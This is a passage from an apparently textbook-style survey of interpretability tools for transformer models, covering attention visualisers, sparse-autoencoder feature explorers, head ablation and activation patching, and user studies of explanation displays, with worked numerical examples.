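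Vig's example of gender bias is easy to read too much into. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", GPT-2 continued a sentence starting with "She" as if the pronoun referred to the nurse, and one starting with "He" as if it referred to the doctor. Because only the pronoun differed, the two continuations are already some evidence of bias. One head attended strongly from "She" to "nurse" and more from "He" to "doctor". That head may have caused the difference in the continuations, but another head may have caused it instead.

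A pattern in one text may be absent from the next. exBERT lets users search a corpus for comparable tokens. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots a head's queries and keys from many texts on one map, where a query close to a key suggests high attention between them. In the models it covers, each query or key is a vector of 64 numbers, which standard projection methods reduce to two or three.

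Queries and keys often form separate clouds, which makes the map hard to read. AttentionViz moves them together by adding the same vector $v$ to every key $y_j$. For a query $x$, this gives

$$x\cdot(y_j+v)=x\cdot y_j+x\cdot v$$

Every score for that query changes by the same amount, so the softmax produces the same weights as before. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 7, 6 and 5.

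Distance is still only a rough guide to attention. For the query (1, 0), a key at (3, 0) gets more attention than a key at (1, 0), even though it is farther away, because its dot product with the query is 3 rather than 1. The map is useful for forming hypotheses about a head's general behaviour, such as Yeh and colleagues' finding that some heads in an image model group patches by hue and brightness. Users can then test the pattern against the actual weights on new images.

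### Searching for similar hidden states

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, take the opposite approach and start from a single phrase. They built their tool for recurrent networks. The user selects a few words and a threshold, and the tool finds the entries of the hidden state that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase. It then searches a corpus for other phrases with the same entries above the threshold. If $S$ is the set of entries for the selected phrase and $C$ the set for a candidate, the candidate's score is

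$$|S\cap C|$$

Suppose entries 4, 17 and 52 stay above 0.3 during "a little prince". A phrase with entries 4, 17, 52 and 80 above the threshold scores 3, and one with only entry 4 scores 1. When candidates tie, those with fewer other entries above the threshold come first. The user sees the 50 best matches and can narrow the search by requiring the entries to be below the threshold just before or after the phrase.

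In a model trained on newspaper text, selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases. The user chose both the phrase and the threshold, so this could have been luck. Strobelt and colleagues therefore compared, outside the tool, the sets of entries for all multi-word phrases in an annotated sample. Noun phrases and verb phrases formed separate groups. This supports the hypothesis that the hidden states distinguish them, though, as with a probe, it doesn't show that the model uses the distinction to predict words.

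Searching for neighbours can also help to locate an error. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes a model translating a German sentence about journeys that begin when it gets dark in the streets. The model left out "dark" and translated the end as "when it gets to the streets". The paper's tool stores the hidden states of 50,000 training sentences and shows the closest ones to any state in the translation. Most neighbours of the German word "dunkel" ("dark") came from sentences that used it in the same sense, so the model seemed to have represented the word correctly.

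The attention from the relevant position to "dunkel" was also strong, and "dark" was almost as probable as "to". But the search procedure that assembles a translation keeps only a few candidates at each step, and it had dropped "dark". When the user forced the choice of "dark" by clicking on it, the rest of the translation was correct. This result is better evidence than the strong attention because it shows that the model could finish the sentence once it had the missing word. Running the search again with more candidates would test the explanation directly.

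### Editing the input

Seq2Seq-Vis also lets the user enter a changed sentence and overlays its translation, attention and hidden states on those of the original. For example, in a model that converts written dates to numbers, changing "March" to "May" moved the attention for the month from the letters "r" and "c" to "y". After the letters "Ma", the stored neighbours were split almost equally between March and May. An edit like this can test which part of the input determines the output, as long as nothing else changes.

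The user can also click on a word to see replacements with similar word vectors. These replacements change the model's input only slightly, but they may change the meaning a great deal, since words like "good" and "bad" often have similar vectors. When the hypothesis concerns meaning, a replacement chosen by a person is safer.

Google's Language Interpretability Tool offers the same kind of edit for classifiers. The user changes an example, adds the new version to the dataset and compares the predictions.

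### Changing an internal value

Seq2Seq-Vis lets the user select an output word, click on the input words that should receive more attention, and overwrite the original attention weights. This tests whether the output depends on where the model attends at that step.

Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, offer changes to the hidden states of current language models. Their tool displays a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer, and each cell contains the word that a variant of the logit lens reads from the hidden state. The variant blends the matrix that turns tokens into vectors with the one that turns the last hidden state into scores. For layer $l$ of $L$, it uses

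$$W^{(l)}=\Big(1-\frac{l}{L}\Big)W_{\text{in}}^{T}+\frac{l}{L}W_{\text{out}}$$

At layer 8 of 32, the result is three quarters input matrix and one quarter output matrix. This method needs no training, unlike the tuned lens.

A second diagram shows information flow as bands between the attention parts, the feed-forward parts and the existing hidden states. If an attention part adds a vector of length 1 to a hidden state of length 4, the attention part receives 1/(1 + 4) = 20% of the flow. As in norm-based analysis, the width of a band reflects a vector's length but not its direction, so a wide band doesn't prove an effect on the output. The LM Transparency Tool also traces information flow, but according to Brunello and colleagues it concentrates on the attention paths that matter most for a chosen hidden state.

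To change a hidden state $h$, the user picks a token to remove and one to insert. With their vectors scaled to length 1, the new state is

$$h'=h+(h\cdot e_{\text{old}})(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})$$

If $h$ is (3, 1), the old token's vector is (1, 0) and the new one's is (0, 1), the result is (0, 4).

Brunello and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to reverse 13843234, and it wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831. The grid showed that a feed-forward part near the end had produced the correct "8", but the "3" remained. In the flow diagram, this part had 1.7% of the flow and the others in its layer had at least 1.8%, a difference too small to explain the error. When they inserted "8" into the hidden state, the model wrote 432348313, with the two digits in the right order but an extra "3" at the end.

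This shows that the hidden state at that point can change the output. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the error, because inserting any digit shortly before the output might make the model write that digit. Inserting a "5" would be a good control. If the model then writes "5", we learn little from the experiment about how the model reverses numbers.

### Finding and steering learned features

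Neuronpedia is a website for browsing the features of sparse autoencoders. For the Gemma Scope autoencoders, it shows texts that activate each feature and a description written by GPT-4o-mini. Users can also enter their own text or steer the model with a feature. The stored activations come from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, about 4.7 million tokens, so a feature that responds to rare wording may have few useful examples.

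*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses this data to search for a concept across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b, each with 16,384 features. It compares the query with every feature's description and counts how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest features belong to each layer. It then ranks the layers on each count and averages the ranks. The ranking relies on the descriptions, so a layer with poorly described features can come last even if it represents the concept well.

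In one ConceptViz example, a user searched for "plant" and chose a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". The tool ranks texts by how strongly they activate the feature and by how closely they match its description. One text with a high activation but a poor match used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature responds partly to the word itself. The user then steered the model with this feature on a prompt about a beautiful garden, and higher strengths produced more plant words. A prompt about a garden already makes plant words likely, so a better test would add a prompt on another subject and a random feature applied at the same strength.

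Many of these tools also place features on a two-dimensional map, which can distort the distances between them. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, found that the map distorted the distance between two features for music albums that were nearest neighbours in the original space. Their tool adds a graph that groups features by their original distances. Anyone using an ordinary map should check those distances before concluding that two features are related.

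Text classifiers need a different way of finding features, because users usually want to know which features are associated with a label or an error. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for this. Its main example is a BERT model that sorts news articles into four topics, with an autoencoder of 6,144 features. The user picks a predicted label and a true label, and SAEfarer ranks the features by how often that combination occurs among the articles that activate them. If a feature activates on 50 articles, and 20 of them are "Sci/Tech" articles that the model labels "Business", the feature scores 40% for that error.

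A feature that activates on only two articles, both misclassified, would get 100%, so it is important to check the activation rate in the same table. The ranking also ignores how strongly a feature activates. One feature's strongest examples were about the Space Shuttle, but a weak example was about being "shuttled" away from a place. Kerrigan and colleagues say that the rankings show correlation, not whether a feature affects the prediction.

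### Comparing two models

Running two models on the same text can test whether fine-tuning or compression changed a behaviour. The Language Interpretability Tool can load two models side by side, and LMDiff compares language models' responses to the same prompt. If removing "not" changes the fine-tuned model's label but not the original model's, fine-tuning probably introduced the dependence on that word, though a single text could be an exception.

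Comparing the internals of two models is harder. There is no reason to expect head 5 in one model to do the same thing as head 5 in a separately trained model. Even in a fine-tuned copy, a head with a similar attention map may have a different effect, because fine-tuning may have changed what the head copies.

### One question in two tools

Suppose the question is whether a sentiment classifier relies on the negation in "The plot is not dull". In the Language Interpretability Tool, the steps are:

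1. Load the classifier and select the review.
2. Delete "not" in the editor and add the result as a new example.
3. Add "The plot is not clever" and "The plot is clever" in the same way.
4. Compare the four probabilities of a positive label.

Suppose the model gives "not dull" a probability of 0.8, "dull" 0.1, "not clever" 0.2 and "clever" 0.9. The first two values are enough to show that the prediction for "not dull" depends on "not". But adding "not" to "clever" lowers the probability, so the model doesn't simply treat "not" as a positive word. The interaction is 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.4.

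InTraVisTo works with models that generate text, so the user must phrase the task as a prompt, such as "Is this review positive or negative? The plot is not dull. Answer:". After generating an answer, the user selects the hidden state above "not" in a middle layer and replaces "not" with "very". If the answer changes to "negative", this hidden state can influence the classification. Inserting an unrelated word shows whether any disturbance has the same effect. If the answer stays the same, earlier layers may already have moved the information about the negation to other positions, so repeating the change in an earlier layer may help.

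The InTraVisTo result applies to the language model and its prompt, not to a separate BERT classifier. For that classifier, SAEfarer could find more reviews to test. The user would rank features by positive reviews misclassified as negative and look for one that activates on "not". Editing those reviews would show whether negation causes the errors.

### Access, size and maintenance

| Tool | Needs | User can change |
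| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTMVis | Exported hidden states | Nothing in the model |
| Seq2Seq-Vis | A translation model in the OpenNMT framework | Input, output words, attention weights |
| BertViz | Attention weights, plus queries and keys for one view | Nothing in the model |
| AttentionViz | Queries and keys from many texts | Nothing in the model |
| InTraVisTo | The weights of a language model | Prompt, hidden states |
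| Neuronpedia, ConceptViz | Sparse autoencoders with descriptions | Test text, strength of a feature |
| SAEfarer | A classifier's weights and a sparse autoencoder for it | Test text |

For a model that is available only through an online service, editing the input is usually the only option.

Large models are difficult to inspect even when their weights are open. Strobelt and colleagues found that LSTMVis became difficult to use above 500 hidden-state entries, and current models often have several thousand. A grid showing every attention head in Llama-3.1-8B would contain 1,024 pictures. The Mistral model in InTraVisTo's interface has weights compressed to four bits. This makes it easier to run, but it may make different errors from the original.

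Precomputed results load quickly but describe only one version of a model. After the model is fine-tuned, the stored examples on Neuronpedia may no longer match what a feature responds to. Computing results live avoids this problem but requires enough hardware to run the model.

Older tools also need a compatibility check in 2026. LSTMVis reads exported files, so it doesn't depend on the software that trained the model. Seq2Seq-Vis relies on a modified version of OpenNMT, so it depends much more on old code. A tool written before rotary position encoding may calculate attention scores without the rotations and display the wrong numbers. Before installing a tool, it helps to check the date of the last code change and the list of supported models. After installation, comparing the displayed attention weights with the model's own on one short text catches many errors.

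### How well the tools help analysts

Most of the evidence for these tools, including BertViz, Seq2Seq-Vis, InTraVisTo and Yan and colleagues' feature explorer, comes from their makers' own examples. These examples show that a tool can lead to a sensible hypothesis when someone who knows it well picks the case. Yeh and colleagues interviewed five researchers before designing AttentionViz, but those interviews show only what the researchers wanted from such a tool, not whether it helped them.

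Strobelt and colleagues also reported that the LSTMVis website had about 19,500 page views in 300 days. Only about 10% of users tried the online demo, and most of those stayed with the datasets from the introductory video. These figures measure interest in the tool, and they suggest that few visitors used the demo to explore their own questions.

The studies of SAEfarer and ConceptViz involved other users, but neither had a control group:

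- Five PhD students explored a news classifier with SAEfarer for 30 minutes. They gave it an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. They wanted to see whole articles, because the short extracts sometimes didn't show whether the model or the label was wrong. Some also doubted the quality of the autoencoders.
- Twelve students used ConceptViz to find a feature for negative emotions and then explored a concept of their choice. Their average ratings for its parts and its usability were between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5.

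These ratings show that the students liked the tools, but not that they reached correct conclusions or did so faster than with a simple list of features. A tool that makes wrong explanations look convincing could also get a high rating. Transformer Explainer has a study with learners, but its purpose is to teach how a transformer works, not to diagnose one.

In a controlled study, researchers could train a classifier with a known fault, such as ignoring "not" in long reviews, and ask two groups of analysts to find it, one using the interactive tool and the other using a notebook for editing texts. They would measure how many people in each group found the fault, how long they took and how often they reported faults that didn't exist. A team choosing a tool for regular use can try this on a small scale by hiding a fault in a model and asking a colleague to find it.

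## Testing a hypothesis about an attention head

Anyone who browses attention patterns will soon have a guess about what some head does. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a tool that Anthropic built for turning such guesses into tests, and they use it to study four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A full test of a head has six steps:

1. Pick a head that is extreme on some metric.
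2. Read its attention patterns on many kinds of text.
3. Write down a guess about when it attends to a token and what it copies.
4. Build inputs on which the guess could fail.
5. Intervene on the head to find out whether the output depends on it.
6. Return to broad data and count how often the guess holds.

### Picking a head and reading its patterns

HeadVis plots all the heads on a chart whose axes the user chooses. One option is the induction score. For text that contains the tokens A B and later A again, this score is the average attention weight from the second A to the first B. A high score indicates an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

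Researchers who choose heads by a metric can miss similar heads that its formula doesn't cover. The induction score counts only exact repeats, but one head attended from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". QK attribution traced this to a match between learned features for the vowel sound. The head then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

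The next risk is reading only the texts with the largest weights. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons. For one neuron, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

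Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the top sets for neurons, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. But they also found patterns in 82% of the top sets for random directions in the hidden state. A pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a special role. The study didn't cover attention heads, but reading a head's top examples involves the same kind of selection.

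It helps to use several datasets and to read examples with lower weights too. Anthropic's *headvis*, the open-source version of the tool, sorts texts into ten bands by the head's largest weight in each text. It leaves out the first position because an attention sink there would dominate the ranking.

### The head that attends to the item that doesn't belong

For one head in the middle layers, the tokens with the highest average weights were mostly places, along with some people and teams. In one text, the head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Nets player. This counted against the hypothesis that the head links teams to their own players.

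Luger and colleagues tested the opposite hypothesis on sentences they wrote. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia in a list of otherwise European countries. They then generated 185 sentences of the form "[five cities] are all cities in [country]", each with one foreign city. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country token to the foreign city than to any other city. Picking a city at random would select the foreign one 20% of the time.

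These sentences don't show whether the head responds to a city outside the named country or to the odd city in the list, because the foreign city is both. A list of four Japanese cities and one French city, followed by "France", would separate the two explanations. The attention weight should go to the Japanese cities if the country matters, and to the French city if the head responds to the odd one in the list.

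The head's queries and keys favour the first explanation. Luger and colleagues recorded the query for each country in "The country X" and the key for each city in "The city X is well known", so no other cities were present. They then subtracted the average query $\bar q$ and the average key $\bar k$. With $q'$ and $k'$ for what remains, the dot product is

$$q\cdot k=\bar q\cdot\bar k+q'\cdot\bar k+\bar q\cdot k'+q'\cdot k'$$

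For a given country, the terms with $\bar k$ are the same for every city, so they cancel in the softmax. The term $\bar q\cdot k'$ is the same for every country. Only $q'\cdot k'$ depends on both the country and the city.

The cosine similarity between $q'$ and $k'$ averaged −0.47 for a country and its own cities, and +0.01 for a country and cities in other countries. The hidden states of a country and its own cities had an average similarity of +0.17, so the head's query and key matrices reverse the sign.

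So the head gives low scores to the country's own cities rather than high scores to the foreign one. Suppose a similarity of 1 adds 6 to the attention score. The country's own cities would then get −2.82 and the foreign city 0.06, so the foreign city would receive about 82% of the five cities' combined attention weight.

The geometry doesn't explain why that weight goes to a city rather than to "are" or "all", because subtracting the averages removes whatever makes the head attend to cities in general.

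### One weight in a real text

In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The reason is not clear from the tokens alone. In QK attribution, the strongest match was between a feature for Ivory Coast and a Zambian feature active at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and its output-value part writes Zambian features to "a".

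When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. It was 0.10 with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, and the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27.

The difference between 0.08 and 0.27 supports the guess, but the fall from 0.87 to 0.08 overstates the effect. Replacing Ivory Coast with a typical African country already lowered the weight to 0.27. That is two-thirds of the total fall in log-odds, which are closer to the scale of attention scores. One possible reason is selection, since a text that stands out for a very high weight will tend to lose some of it after almost any change.

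The hypothesis also became looser. In the generated sentences, a country attended to the city that didn't fit, but here the attention comes from the country that doesn't fit. Luger and colleagues treat both as examples of attention between something that fits and something that doesn't. That may be right, but this broader hypothesis is harder to refute because it allows many more pairs.

### Ablating the head

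These experiments show where the head attends, but testing whether the model's output depends on it requires changing the head itself.

The simplest way to test what a head does is to replace its output with zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly better to use the average output over a dataset, because zero has no special meaning inside the network. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) leaves the value vectors unchanged and makes the attention weights equal, so that at the fourth token, each of the four available positions gets 0.25. The head still copies information, but equally from all available tokens instead of from selected ones.

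If removing the head changes the output, the output depended on something the head normally provides. The test doesn't show what that was, and if the head has several roles, removing it disables all of them at once. If the output stays the same, the head may be unimportant, or later heads may have compensated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 Small, one backup head's contribution to completing names rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the main heads were removed.

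A clear attention pattern is a poor guide to the effect of intervening on a head. In a review of research on head interventions, Kadem and Zheng report that some heads with readable patterns were dispensable, while others with obscure patterns were critical. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) describes two heads in the same layer of a transformer for tabular data. Their attention was equally concentrated, but ablating one had a large effect and ablating the other had almost none.

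Kadem and Zheng also describe work in which suppressing heads linked to toxic language reduced toxic output more than suppressing random heads did. This result is useful for controlling a model, but it doesn't show that those heads process only toxic language.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces one of a model's internal values with the value from another prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". To test a head, a researcher records its output on the Eiffel Tower prompt, inserts that output while the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and checks whether the answer moves towards "Paris".

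Let $d$ be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", before the softmax. The effect of the patch is

$$E=\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{Colosseum}}}{d_{\text{Eiffel}}-d_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

If $d$ is 3 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −1 on the Colosseum prompt and 1 after patching, the head's output restores half the difference.

The experiment can also run in reverse, by inserting the Colosseum value into the Eiffel Tower run to see whether "Paris" disappears. The two directions test different claims. If the answer requires information from two heads, restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back, but damaging either one destroys it. If either head is enough, restoring one brings it back and damaging one has no effect. *PatchLens* therefore goes too far when it concludes from an unchanged output that the information was elsewhere.

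| Result | What it supports | What could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation changes the output | The model needed something the head provides | An unnatural internal state, or a head with several roles |
| Ablation changes nothing | The model can manage without the head | Compensation by later heads |
| Inserting the head's original output restores the answer | That output is enough, given the rest of the run | Earlier parts of the network may have done the work |
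| Inserting its output from another prompt breaks the answer | The answer depends on what the head carries about the difference between the prompts | Other prompts may give a different result |

All patching results depend on the pair of prompts. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) asked a model to complete "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to". Patching found one of the three heads known to copy the right name when they replaced the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the first two names instead.

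Zhang and Nanda also compared replacing names with adding random noise to them. With noise, these heads' average weight on the correct name fell from 0.58 to 0.26, and their average weight on the other name was 0.21. Natural replacements kept the normal pattern but swapped the names' roles, so they are a better choice where they exist.

The choice of measurement also affects which heads a test finds. With the second "John" replaced, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so a head that makes that name less likely could lower its probability by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda missed one such head, 11.10 (layer 11, head 10), when they measured probabilities, but found it when they measured the difference in scores.

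A patching test for the head in Claude could use the sentence "Lyon, Nice, Osaka, Lille and Paris are all cities in France. True or false?" and a second version that replaces Osaka with a French city. The test would copy the head's output at "France" from the first version into the second. If later layers use this output to answer the question, the answer should move towards "false". Doing the same with a random head from the same layer would provide a control.

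### Returning to broad data

Luger and colleagues went back to the head's ordinary examples with their guess in mind and found that many didn't clearly fit. Some weren't about places, and others showed attention between places in the same region, with no odd one out. They concluded that they had isolated part of what the head does with places.

If a hypothesis is written as a rule that a program can apply, researchers can measure how much of the head's behaviour it explains. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a learned feature that predicts "board" when the text repeats a word that "board" followed earlier. They checked whether the feature was active only where the rule applied, and whether it was active everywhere the rule applied. In a million tokens, they found 68 cases where the rule applied but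 the feature was inactive. They read all of them and found that "board" was a bad prediction there, often because another repeated phrase was a stronger match.

Suppose that, for the head in Claude, 300 of 1,000 token pairs with a large weight fit the rule, and 360 of 400 pairs that fit the rule have a large weight. The rule would be right in 90% of the cases it covers but would account for only 30% of the head's large weights. The 185 generated sentences measure only how often the rule is right in the cases it covers.

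### Three behaviours in one head

A narrow dataset can hide most of what a head does. Anthropic studied an early-layer head that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues later studied the same head on broad data and found that it also connects the pieces of split words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the pieces of years, such as "1" and "776". Heads with several roles may be common. Kissane and colleagues examined the features most associated with each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles.

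When the researchers tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The attention patterns and QK attributions had suggested that it handles all years from 1000 to 1999, since the tokenizer splits them all in the same way. Changing one value at a time is an easy way to find such a limit, which examples with large weights can't reveal because the years on which the head fails never appear among them.

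Luger and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which projects vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. This supports the interpretation that the head has three behaviours, but vectors in separate clusters don't always have different effects. For example, the queries (10, 1) and (−10, 1) are far apart, but both have a dot product of 1 with the key (0, 1), so they produce the same attention weights if all the head's keys lie along that direction. The projection can also leave out a direction in which the behaviours differ.

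A stronger test would be to build three separate heads, one for each behaviour, and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output. Luger and colleagues propose this as future work.

### A guess that is too vague to fail

Another head had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its top examples contained such questions. On broad data, it also took part in classifying sentiment and following dialogue between two speakers. In the projection, its queries and keys formed one continuous cloud, with no sign of separate behaviours.

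QK attribution suggested that in each case the head matches content marked as relevant with a position where the model is about to produce that content. The features differed between cases, but the head's key matrix mapped the feature for "correct answer" close to other features for relevant content, even though their directions in the hidden state were almost unrelated. For the head that handles years, the same analysis found only features about years.

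Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single general role, but they say they cannot describe it precisely enough to test. Almost any token that a head attends to could count as relevant. Testing the guess would require defining relevance without using the head's attention, for example by having people mark the relevant words before seeing the weights.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) proposes a much more precise hypothesis about head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes "love" less likely, and so "war" more likely. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found only that the head made the right answer less likely. The hypothesis would explain that result on the name-completion task, where the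 right answer is itself a word copied from the text.

This guess was precise enough to turn into an ablation. McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head did except attending to strongly predicted words and lowering their scores. They then measured how much of the head's effect survived:

$$\text{share explained}=1-\frac{D_{\text{mechanism}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{ablated}}$ is the average distance between the model's normal output probabilities and those after replacing the head's direct effect with its average. $D_{\text{mechanism}}$ is the same average distance when only the proposed mechanism remains. Distances of 0.100 and 0.023, for example, would give 77%.

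Across a broad sample of web text, the result was 76.9%, whereas a wrong hypothesis could have scored close to zero. The explanation leaves out the remaining 23.1%, and McDougall and colleagues also say they can't predict exactly when or how strongly the head acts.

### What the open-source release lacks

The public version of HeadVis omits two functions that Luger and colleagues used to study the head for items that don't belong. One shows the head's attention on a sentence the user types in, which was essential for testing the guess on new sentences. The other ranks all heads by the attention weight between two chosen tokens, which helped to find the earlier head that wrote the Zambian features.

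Anthropic published a working display but only outlines of the programs that prepare the data and answer live requests. The outlines describe how to add custom sentences and QK attribution, but users must write the code themselves or have a coding model write it. Attribution also requires a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. The specification has no functions for ranking heads on a pair of tokens, ablation or patching. Anthropic doesn't maintain the code.

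Neuronpedia offers an easier way to browse heads. It now hosts HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models and lets users search for heads by metric, as Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*. All the pages use text from the same dataset, so a pattern found there still needs checking on other kinds of text.

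## Showing the explanation to users

An analyst can test an attention head by ablating it and seeing whether the output changes. People who use a finished system usually can't do this, so they rely on the picture they are shown. Researchers seldom check how people interpret such pictures. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and only 11% included a user study. Among the 34 people they surveyed, 44.1% had trouble explaining their results to end users.

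People want explanations for different purposes, and each purpose needs its own display and its own test:

| Purpose | What to show | What to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding whether to accept one output | The output, its probability and evidence the user can check | Correct decisions, counted separately for right and wrong outputs |
| Predicting the model | How the model tends to respond, and to what | Accuracy in predicting its outputs on new inputs, with and without the display |
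| Learning how the model works | The steps of a computation on an example the learner can change | Answers to questions about the mechanism |

Asking people whether they liked the display measures none of these.

### Medical experts judging articles

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, tested attention weights on a realistic task. Five medical experts from different specialties each sorted 200 research articles by study design, such as systematic review or randomised trial. They worked in Epistemonikos, a platform for medical evidence. A browser extension showed the label and probability that XLNet, a 2019 transformer, predicted for each article. It also marked the words of the abstract by attention weight, averaged over the heads of the last layer.

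The experts saw the weights as a shaded background, as darker or lighter text, or as a bar under each word. A fourth version had plain text. After each article, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the probability and the marked words had been.

The marked words got low ratings, averaging about 3 at best, while the probability averaged above 4 for every type of article, whichever display accompanied it. Bars were the lowest-rated way of marking words, averaging 1.75 for systematic reviews, compared with 2.58 for the shaded background, and 1.62 for randomised trials, compared with 2.34 for text brightness. Design guidelines favour bars because people judge lengths more accurately than shades, but an expert skimming an abstract probably wants to find the relevant words, not compare their exact weights.

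The experts also filled in a standard workload questionnaire. Lower is better in every column except the last, where they rated their own performance:

| Display | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 46.1 | 49.7 | 27.8 | 61.6 |
| Shaded background | 37.2 | 42.4 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| Text brightness | 49.1 | 54.3 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 59.1 |

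Shading was the best way to draw the weights, but these figures don't establish that it was better than plain text. Shading took less effort than plain text, yet the experts felt they had done better with plain text. Carvallo and colleagues suggest that the experts were used to the plain interface. With five people and standard deviations of about 15 to 31 points, one or two experts could have caused most of the differences.

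We don't know whether the preferred displays led to better decisions, because the paper doesn't report how accurately the experts classified articles with each one. The study would have had trouble measuring this anyway, because XLNet was right on about 97% of its test articles. At that rate, an expert would see roughly six errors in 200 similar articles, or one or two per display, and would do very well by accepting every label. A better test would include more articles that the model gets wrong.

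The low ratings also don't show whether highlighted words can help. Averaged attention weights from a model's last layer are a poor guide to what the model used, so the experts may have been right to find them unhelpful. A comparison with randomly highlighted words would have shown whether the weights helped the experts at all.

### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability is the degree to which people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cites work on it from 2016 onwards and notes that an explainability programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, defined it in terms of users predicting a model's behaviour. Early evaluations relied on controlled studies with people, which are hard to run on a large scale.

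One common design, which Hase and Bansal used in 2020, has people predict the model's outputs before and after they see explanations. The result is a difference in accuracy:

$$\text{gain}=\text{accuracy with explanations}-\text{accuracy without}$$

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used this design with 28 participants and GPT-4, a 2023 language model. Participants saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a changed version. They then predicted again with an explanation written by GPT-4. The explanations were text rather than internal signals, but the same test would work for a heatmap.

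Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. When the new question reversed an assumption in the original, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, still worse than guessing. Some of the increase in confidence may come from predicting a second time, since no group made both predictions without an explanation.

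The participants' comments suggest when explanations help. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant could apply this fact directly to a question about school lunches. Another compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred from this that the model would call police officers' work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. This second explanation sounded relevant but didn't determine the model's next answer.

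Many researchers now use language models in place of human participants because it is easier. In Hong and Roth's tests, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Those averages cover explanations from three models, so they can't be compared directly with the 2 points for people, but the gap is very large. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also warns that models used this way can bypass the explanations. A capable model can often answer the new question by itself, and would then do well whatever the explanation contained.

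How much explanations help users also depends on the task. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes a 2025 study of longer generated answers, in which explanations helped more with skill-based tasks than with knowledge-based ones. A gain on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence that explanations will help with another.

### Showing a chatbot's internal traits

There is some evidence that internal signals can help people anticipate a chatbot's behaviour. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built a display of six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each trait, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer questions under instructions to show the trait or its opposite. The difference between the average hidden states gives a direction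 $v$. If $a$ is the hidden state at the last token of the user's message, the trait's score is

$$s=\frac{a\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

For example, with $a=(3,1)$ and $v=(2,0)$, the score is 6/4 = 1.5. The score is available before the model writes its reply, so the display can update immediately.

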